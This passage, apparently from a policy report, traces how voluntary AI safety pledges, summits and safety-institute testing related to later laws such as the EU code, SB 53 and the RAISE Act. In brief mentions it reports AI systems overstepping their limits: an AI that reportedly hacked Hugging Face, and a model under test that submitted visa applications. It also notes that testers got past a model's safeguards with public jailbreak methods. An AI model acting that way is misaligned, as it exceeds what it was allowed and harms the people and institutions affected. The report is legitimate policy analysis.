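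There is little sign in either case that voluntary measures displaced legislation. The Senate had failed to pass a major cybersecurity bill in 2012, before the framework existed, and the privacy bill failed because it had too little support. But the framework may have made it easier for Congress to leave cybersecurity alone afterwards, particularly once large companies were using the framework.

The binding rules that did follow were also easy to undo. As Liu points out, a president can cancel an executive order with a signature. A purchasing rule applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, so a company can legally avoid it by choosing not to.

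### Whether the effect carries over to states

Almost all of this evidence concerns American or German politics. In the two surveys by Malhotra and colleagues, federal staff made up only 11 percent of the officials in the first and 6 percent in the second, and neither survey included a question about a treaty.

The arithmetic of the worked example also applies to treaties between states. Here the supporters are governments that want a treaty, and to pass it they must offer concessions and fight for ratification at home. If a reluctant state voluntarily does almost half of what the treaty would require, the rest may no longer be worth the concessions and the fight. Nuclear testing since the 1990s may be an example. Voluntary moratoria on testing provide most of what the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would, which probably makes ratification seem less urgent, although the treaty's opponents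 in the US Senate also had other objections.

On many international subjects, however, supporters of a treaty could not get one even if there were no voluntary text, so the voluntary text displaces nothing. Malaysia and India had refused a forest convention before governments agreed on the forest principles, and Russia would have blocked a treaty on autonomous weapons with or without the eleven guiding principles. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies are more likely to have displaced binding rules, because rich countries already had them when they insisted that any UN code for companies be voluntary too. But these countries would probably have resisted binding duties for their companies anyway.

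Displacement should therefore matter most when a treaty is briefly possible, as it may be after a disaster. The 1985 guidelines on nuclear accidents did not prevent a treaty after Chernobyl, probably because the Soviet Union's silence about the accident had made it clear that voluntary rules were not enough. A pledge that companies or governments appeared to be keeping would be a better excuse for inaction.

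A pledge can also reduce the demand for domestic law without preventing a binding international commitment. The German government wanted a serious climate policy to present at the Berlin conference, and the industry declaration provided one. In their *Joint Statement by Keidanren / BDI* (November 1995), the German and Japanese industry federations opposed an energy tax and supported voluntary agreements. Two years later both countries accepted binding emission targets in the Kyoto Protocol. A government can have a binding obligation to other states to meet a target and still rely on voluntary efforts by its own industry, but it then bears the risk that industry will fall short.

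Company pledges are more likely to hold back a treaty indirectly, by delaying national laws. If the chemical industry had persuaded Congress that voluntary cuts in CFCs were enough, DuPont would not have expected strict American rules and would have had less reason to want a treaty.

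## From company pledges to national and EU law

The seven AI companies that made promises to the White House in July 2023 intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects came into force. In its fact sheet, archived by AGORA, the government said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Abbott and Snidal would recognise the promises as soft law meant as a stage towards binding law. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, and the binding rules had come from the EU and a few American states.

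### Eight promises to the White House

The companies made eight commitments in 2023. They promised to have both staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

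The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could sign without taking on any obligations for its current products. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than each company's own best. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Companies got a point for each indicator they had met, judging by what they had published up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments. The worst results were on protecting model weights,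 where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

The low scores show how little outsiders can find out about whether companies kept their promises, because the White House created no way to monitor the commitments. They do not mean that companies broke half of them. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Several signatories hardly develop their own models, and Apple had signed up only five months before evidence collection ended.

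The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what the companies did, the question Downs and his colleagues would ask. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers, took the top six places, and they probably had the largest safety teams before they signed. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a pledge.

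### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 repeat all eight White House promises in a single paragraph, in nearly the same words. They also spread these promises abroad, since the sixteen original signatories in AGORA's copy include companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France, Canada and China. They added a promise to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below them.

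Anthropic had already written such a framework in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul pledge. In these frameworks, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft before it goes further. If it cannot, it must hold the model back.

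These rules have sometimes had an effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the leading frameworks contain firm commitments to halt or withhold a model and name the people who decide. But each company applies its framework alone, and its rivals and governments do not know how it would reason in a crisis.

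The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. In 2025 the evaluation group METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks, ten from the original sixteen and two from the later four. The six original signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. One of the ten, xAI, had only a draft in time for Paris and took six months to produce the final version it had promised within three.

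About six in ten signatories met the one exact duty in the Seoul text. The companies that met it build most of the strongest models outside China. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, was on METR's list, and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

### What the laws took over

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks but gives little detail on how. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign must still meet the act's requirements and show by other means that it does.

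*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the code's safety chapter with six American state bills, the Seoul commitments and a law that Anthropic proposed in 2025. All nine include four duties: write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised all four. The table compares the Seoul text with the EU code, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

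| Clause | Seoul pledge | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish | Send to regulator; publish a summary if needed | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Stop if risk is too high | Yes, by the company's thresholds | Yes, by the company's criteria | No | No |
| Outside evaluators | Explain their role, "if at all" | Usually required | Disclose any use | Disclose any use |
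| Report serious incidents | No | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | None | 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Applies from | May 2024 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

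The strictest promise companies made at Seoul, to stop, became enforceable only in Europe. The two American laws require companies to follow their own frameworks but let them decide what the frameworks say. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company therefore risks a fine if it breaks its published rules but not if it weakens them first, which could encourage companies to promise less.

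The laws also contain duties that the Seoul text lacks, such as deadlines for reporting incidents. The state bills usually use computing power to determine which models they cover, a test that CSIS traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order. Part of that order therefore survived in state law after his successor revoked it.

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, and would have placed duties on cloud providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition and commissioned an expert report that emphasised transparency. SB 53, by the same senator, followed a year later without the shutdown requirement. Legislators in both California and New York also removed mandatory outside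 evaluation from their bills.

This pattern rests on few cases, and Illinois is an exception because its SB 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved in mid-2026, requires outside evaluation. Still, the pattern resembles the international cases, where governments adopted rules that placed a fairly light burden on the leading players.

The dates in the table still held in December 2026. The EU had postponed its rules on high-risk systems that July but not those on models, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its AI hacked the company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that the AI's autonomy is no defence.

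### What the companies asked for

Neofunctionalists predict that firms come to want common rules. Some AI companies have asked for rules, but mostly for a single national law.

OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, then opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. In August 2025 it asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or agreed to testing by a federal agency. This is close to what the theory predicts, since the company wanted one set of duties to count in several places. But it was seeking relief from a state law and did not ask for a treaty.

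Anthropic gave qualified support to the amended SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and described its own proposal as suitable for state, federal or international law. It already did most of what SB 53 requires, so complying would cost its competitors more. This fits Lyon's account of companies that act alone, as DuPont did on CFCs, well.

Other companies and some governments resisted. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had young AI companies to protect, unsuccessfully proposed that codes of conduct replace binding duties for general-purpose models in the AI Act. In the United States, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a political group that campaigned against state AI laws and targeted the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

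By December 2026, more of the industry was appealing to Congress. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic and OpenAI published their views on regulation within days of each other, ahead of a Democratic-led Congress. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also proposed a standalone regulator. Fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and a clear federal law could make such claims more predictable.

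The prediction is partly right. Companies want a uniform set of rules when they face several binding ones, as the firms behind the EU's single market did. For now, a federal law would solve most of that problem for AI companies, and they have put much less effort into international rules.

### Promises that stayed soft or slipped

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its framework's best-known promise, to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on. Mengesha notes that the framework had already allowed Anthropic to lower some safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them. OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025.

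Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers because they reduce flexibility that may be valuable under competition. A trigger set too low also costs money and damages credibility, while one set too high lets harm build up. He cites climate experiments in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they wanted the group to succeed.

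In the same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The two decisions are consistent if the company will accept a limit that also binds its rivals but not one that binds only itself. When a voluntary pledge fails, it can thus create demand for law. This resembles Schmitter's idea that moderate disappointment leads members to strengthen an arrangement.

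In spring 2026 the US government considered a binding review of new models, then dropped it. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House adviser, then spoke of an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". But Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, only invites companies to give national security agencies early access. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The framework for the reviews was still confidential in September, when advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

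Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to stop non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. It was evidently willing to bind a developer when it saw a threat from foreigners, and it already had the legal power to do so.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the next pledge, a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to put internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

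The accord's origins fit the displacement view fairly well. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive conceived the accord in conversation with the Speaker of the House and circulated the draft. Public alarm about AI was high after the Hugging Face incident, and companies have most reason to offer a pledge at such times. However, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, a pledge reduced support for regulation much less when part of the industry stayed out. The accord also leaves room for law, with the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". But it sets no date for deciding, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

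*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the commitment as a path to a standard for self-regulation. By contrast, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The accord has since become more precise. A White House task force took charge of it in October. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force told companies to report such incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In December it agreed dates with the six companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor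 model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they are to have a safety team, an auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have held a board review by the January date.

In Schmitter's terms this is a modest build-up, because the same promises now have a supervising body and deadlines. But nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish or decided what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The arrangement resembles what American law requires for listed companies' accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Unlike financial auditors, who answer to a federal regulator, these auditors will answer to the companies that hire them.

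The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are softer still. They came from a meeting King Charles held with AI companies in Scotland that September. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the talks, says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The ten principles call for human accountability, a fair sharing of benefits and "prudence at the frontier". None is as exact as the Seoul commitment to publish a framework by a set date, so companies' promises have not become steadily more precise since 2023.

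### Whether the laws came from the pledges

Washington was the most likely place for pledges to lead to a law, because companies made their 2023 promises there and the government said it would legislate. Congress has not passed one, but California and New York, which had no part in those promises, have. Political differences explain this better than the pledges do.

The voluntary pledges also had little influence on the EU's decision to legislate. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before companies announced their pledges at the White House. Both the pledges and these duties were responses to the alarm that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

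The pledges did shape the content of the laws. The idea of a written safety framework, with capability thresholds and planned safeguards, came from the companies. Anthropic's version predates the Seoul commitments, the EU code and every state bill in CSIS's comparison. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators describe voluntary frameworks as an established industry practice and give the uneven quality of company reporting as the reason to make it mandatory. Without the pledges, the EU would probably still have passed a law on general-purpose models, but its code and the state laws would have looked different.

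It is harder to tell whether the pledges weakened the laws. Companies' existing practice may have shown legislators what was feasible, or it may have become the most that companies would accept. SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, which suggests that existing practice became a limit. But SB 1047 failed when voluntary frameworks were still new, and the safety protocol it would have required resembled them.

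Laws have also influenced voluntary pledges. In September 2024, after adopting the AI Act, the EU persuaded more than a hundred companies to promise to apply parts of it early. Illinois approved mandatory outside evaluation months before six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, though there is no evidence that one led to the other.

This is much like the history of the nuclear accident treaty, in which governments turned voluntary guidelines into a treaty after an accident gave them a reason to. Legislators have drawn on the text of the pledges several times. If the next Congress passes a law, its drafters will be able to copy the accord's provisions on auditors and board committees, as well as the state laws that companies have already adapted to.

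## Summits and the network of AI safety institutes

Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, governments have made few binding commitments to each other on AI safety. They have made most of their voluntary commitments at four summits, and have also set up a network of the government institutes that test AI models.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories agreed to identify shared risks, develop policies to deal with them and meet again, but they accepted no limits on developers. They also backed a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. On the second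 day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading developers that governments should help test models before and after release.

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Alongside the leaders' declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. One of their examples was a model that gives someone real help in making a chemical or biological weapon. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. None of the other promises governments made to each other at the four summits was more exact than this one, but the French summit produced no common thresholds.

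At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI. Most of it concerned access for poorer countries, jobs and energy use. France and its partners also launched a foundation for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 attracted the most signatures. Fortune (2026) counted 88 signatories when the declaration came out, and the later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 (90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund). The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all signed. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The signatories mostly "take note of" projects such as a charter on access to computing, which is how diplomats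 acknowledge something without promising to support it. Companies also made two voluntary commitments, to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
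| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | About 60 | 92 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main promise | Study frontier risks together | Link the institutes; propose thresholds for severe risk | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Spread the benefits of AI |
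| Precision | Low | Moderate, with proposals due before Paris | Low | Very low |
| Follow-up | Scientific report; next summit | The institutes' network, but nobody for the thresholds | New foundation; next summit | None in the text |

### Two refusals, and what the signatures cost

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Britain therefore seemed to want more governance, while the United States seemed to want less. Downing Street said it did not know Washington's reasons and was not following its lead.

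A year later, Britain and the United States both signed the summit text in New Delhi. The British complaint applies at least as well to that text, which has one short passage on security and nothing on global governance. Britain may have changed its mind about how much these texts matter, or it may have found it easier to refuse, and then to accept, alongside the United States.

The change of government in Washington probably explains more about why the New Delhi text had the least on safety than the number of signatories does, though four summits are too few to separate the causes cleanly. The American government that took office between Bletchley and New Delhi opposed both safety rules and international oversight of AI, and the New Delhi text contains nothing it would object to. The hosts also mattered, because France and India wanted to talk about investment and access. There is some evidence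 that larger groups agree to less, since New Delhi had the most signatures and a small group at Seoul made the most precise promise. But the United States and China both signed the Bletchley text, which addressed catastrophic harm, so a broad group can still agree to a text about danger.

MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) took the American signature as a sign of a worldwide shift towards voluntary safety measures, but the earlier declarations were also voluntary. The larger change was in subject, from the dangers of frontier models to the benefits of using AI.

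Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of the programme. The gap between summits has grown each time, from about six months to nine, twelve and now sixteen. These longer gaps would matter less if a permanent body worked on the promises between summits, and the institutes' network is currently the closest thing to one.

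### The network and its means

At the Seoul summit, leaders adopted a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network to build on it, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Unveils AI Safety Goals at AI Seoul Summit*. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding mission statement describes it as a forum of technical bodies that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. The statement lists research, testing, guidance, and help for countries with less expertise as the network's areas of work, but gives it no powers.

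The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, although it has had a counterpart organisation since early 2025. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) anticipated this problem. It rates a group drawn from the Seoul signatories high for expertise and speed of response but low for legitimacy. It suggests using that group for standards that depend on shared values, such as safety thresholds, and separate groups that add China or a wide range of countries for other standards. That is sensible for a first draft, but thresholds written without China would be an awkward starting point for a treaty with China.

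The network has no common budget and no permanent secretariat. In San Francisco, governments and foundations announced about $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, but members pay for their own staff and tests. Their budgets differ widely. Britain started its institute with £100 million, while the US Congress gave the American one up to $10 million in its first full year. The United States chaired the network at first, and Britain has coordinated it since December 2025, so civil servants who answer to one member do the work of a secretariat. Nobody's career depends on the network, whereas Haas's mediators had careers that depended on the common body.

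### What the joint tests found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in time for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts about a text it was given. The main lesson was that small differences in testing method could change the results.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants, but not the United States. The institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were slightly weaker overall outside English. They also found that people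 still had to check the grades AI systems gave the answers.

A third exercise in 2025, again without the United States, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The institutes looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, and found that agents behaved safely less often than models had in conversation.

A rule based on test results is precise enough to enforce only if institutes test models in the same way. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on one attempt in five. An institute that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one that allows ten will see at least one success about 89 percent of the time. If a treaty banned the release of models "able to" do the task, both institutes could test the same model correctly and disagree about whether it was banned.

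The American and British institutes also tested some models jointly, with the developers' help. In late 2024 they examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly known methods. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45 percent, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 percent. The institutes published both reports after the companies had released the models.

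### From safety to security and measurement

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The United States followed in June 2025, renaming its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some agencies still use the old term, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand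 causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The American centre was renamed, but its work changed little, at least at first. According to Tom's Hardware, its core task in May 2026 was still testing frontier models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. Britain's institute had also kept the subjects most relevant to catastrophic harm.

When its members met in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the change as a response to the pace of AI development in its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American account is more political. NIST, the parent agency of the American centre, says in *International Network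 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre takes part to spread practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests".

The San Diego meeting led to a list of eight points of agreement, which the British institute published as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are basic. For example, evaluators should know why they are running a test and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it.

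In July 2026 members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first joint guide, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing, automatically graded tests, and it tells them to define what they are measuring, check automatic grades against human ones, and record each change they make to get better results from a model. The guide draws heavily on draft guidance from the American centre.

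The guide leaves out most of the tests that a safety rule would need. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, or tests of agents and of how a model tends to behave. It also omits studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do otherwise, which the ministers at Seoul would have needed for their threshold on weapons. Members say they may cover these topics later, and they plan to work on agents next.

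### What companies let the institutes see

Companies have given the institutes access through agreements, mostly with one government at a time. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute see their major new models before and after release, according to Wccftech. The institute could suggest improvements but not delay a launch. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted similar terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government renegotiated the two older agreements. The companies have not published the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how long testers get with a model or whether they see it without its safeguards.

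Under these agreements, the American and British bodies, both using their new names, jointly tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems, and the companies then fixed security weaknesses (NIST, 2025). OpenAI said it had fixed one set of flaws, in an agent that could operate a computer for its user, within one business day.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 made the arrangement more national. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the US government is to get its voluntary preview of a model before any other "trusted partner", and that the threshold for including a model is classified. An institute in London or Singapore therefore cannot see the rules Washington uses to decide what to test, and may have to wait its turn. The export controls on Anthropic's models that month also showed that the US government can cut off foreigners' access altogether.

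American testing became more secretive at the same time. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). Its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is part of the Commerce Department.

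### More tasks but no more authority

The network's record gives some support to spillover theory, which predicts that shared tasks multiply. The network began with one pilot test and now runs exercises on several subjects, writes guidance and publishes papers. Some of this work grew directly out of earlier difficulties, which Haas would recognise as functional pressure on a small scale. The first exercise showed that methods affected results, so members needed to agree on methods, and the joint guide was a step towards that. The San Diego meeting left five open questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had written papers on three of them by July 2026.

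But the network's work has also narrowed. Its founders wanted it to suggest solutions to the risks of advanced AI. It now concentrates on measuring what models can do, and its members have done less on what governments should do with the results. Two open questions have no paper, and one of them is whether evaluators should work from a theory of how a model could cause harm.

The prediction that shared bodies would gain authority has failed so far. The network cannot require access to a model, publish findings over a member's objection or give orders to a company. Governments gained more access between 2024 and 2026, but not through the network. The American government made its own agreements with companies, and the EU gained legal powers over developers through the AI Act.

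The network's choice of models may explain part of this. Its first two joint exercises used models whose weights anyone can download, so it did not have to ask anyone for access and met no problem that more authority would have solved. Exercises on unreleased models would create the pressure the theory depends on, though the United States would probably have to agree to them first.

In Schmitter's table, the founding of the network in 2024 counts as spill-around, because governments took on a new joint task without giving anyone new authority. The network's position in 2026 is closest to encapsulation, though none of Schmitter's seven outcomes strictly covers a network whose aims have narrowed and which still has no authority. Spillback does not fit, because the network never had any authority to lose.

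The network's work could gain legal force through the EU without any change to the network. The EU's member body is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. The EU's code of practice requires model tests to be valid and reproducible, according to a footnote in the joint guide. If the Commission accepted tests that followed the network's guidance as good evidence of compliance, developers would have a reason to follow that guidance. Companies would still owe this duty to the EU, and it would not bind any other government.

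### Governments or staff

An intergovernmentalist can explain most of this history by what governments wanted. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement within a month of taking office and renamed its institute that summer. Six months later, the network dropped "safety" from its title. Britain had renamed its own institute earlier, under a Labour government that was courting AI investment. The expansion of American testing in 2026 also fits this explanation. Axios reported that it marked a sharp change in White House policy, and it came a month after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos. The government had a new reason to want tests, which the network had not requested.

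One argument for the network is that methods and working relationships last longer than policies. American and British staff kept testing models together after both institutes changed their names. After two years, all ten members are still in the network. The United States hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network was not among the 66 international organisations from which President Trump ordered withdrawals in January 2026. South Korea's institute survived the removal of a president and a change of governing party in 2025, and the country's AI law now provides for it.

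This reply is partly right, but American membership is weak evidence for it. Membership requires very little of the United States and lets it shape the methods that other countries use, which is the reason its own agency gives for taking part. Moravcsik would expect a government to stay in an arrangement like that. Staff ties also last only as long as the staff stay. The American centre's director lasted four days in spring 2026 before officials pushed him out, and his successor did not become permanent director. Congress could make the centre harder to disrupt by passing a bill that would write it into law. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year.

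Both accounts predict that the network will carry on publishing guides while its members' governments do not mind, so another guide would tell us little. The more useful cases are those in which the staff's work and a government's wishes diverge:

- **The guidance on agents.** American staff may help write and sign it while the White House keeps their own research private. That would suggest that professional ties have some force. If the other nine members publish without them, or if the guidance avoids subjects that Washington considers sensitive, governments are in control.
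- **The next change of government in a leading member.** If the network's methods and aims swing back with a new administration in Washington, it has been following policy all along. If an administration that dislikes the network finds that its own agencies and companies depend on the shared methods, and keeps them for that reason, the neofunctionalists have a point.
- **The order of events before any new power.** Spillover requires the institutes to ask for better access first. A government that grants access after a cyberattack, with no such request on record, is responding to the attack.
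- **Findings that change a policy.** Joint tests might persuade a reluctant government to accept a duty it had earlier refused. To show this, researchers would need the officials' own papers or testimony.

The institutes could help by recording what access they asked for and what companies refused. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be as open about their methods as they safely can, and a list of refused requests would reveal few dangerous details. It would also show whether anyone in the network is dissatisfied enough to want more authority.

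## Binding AI agreements and the bargaining between major powers

The institutes' joint tests bind no government, and the only treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, not the summits. In September 2019, four years before the Bletchley summit, the Council set up a committee to consider a treaty. A second committee negotiated the text from 2022, and the Council's ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The Council's 46 member states, the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations. Companies, campaign groups and academics attended as observers, according to the Council of Europe.

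The convention therefore did not begin as a summit promise, although it incorporates some older soft law. Its definition of an AI system closely follows the one the OECD agreed in November 2023 for its non-binding recommendation.

### What the convention requires

Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. The text sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, privacy and equal treatment. Governments must give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights, and must have a process for finding and reducing risks. Each government must also consider banning or suspending uses that it judges incompatible with human rights.

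The convention has broad exceptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. Most of a developer's work on a frontier model before release would fall under the research exception.

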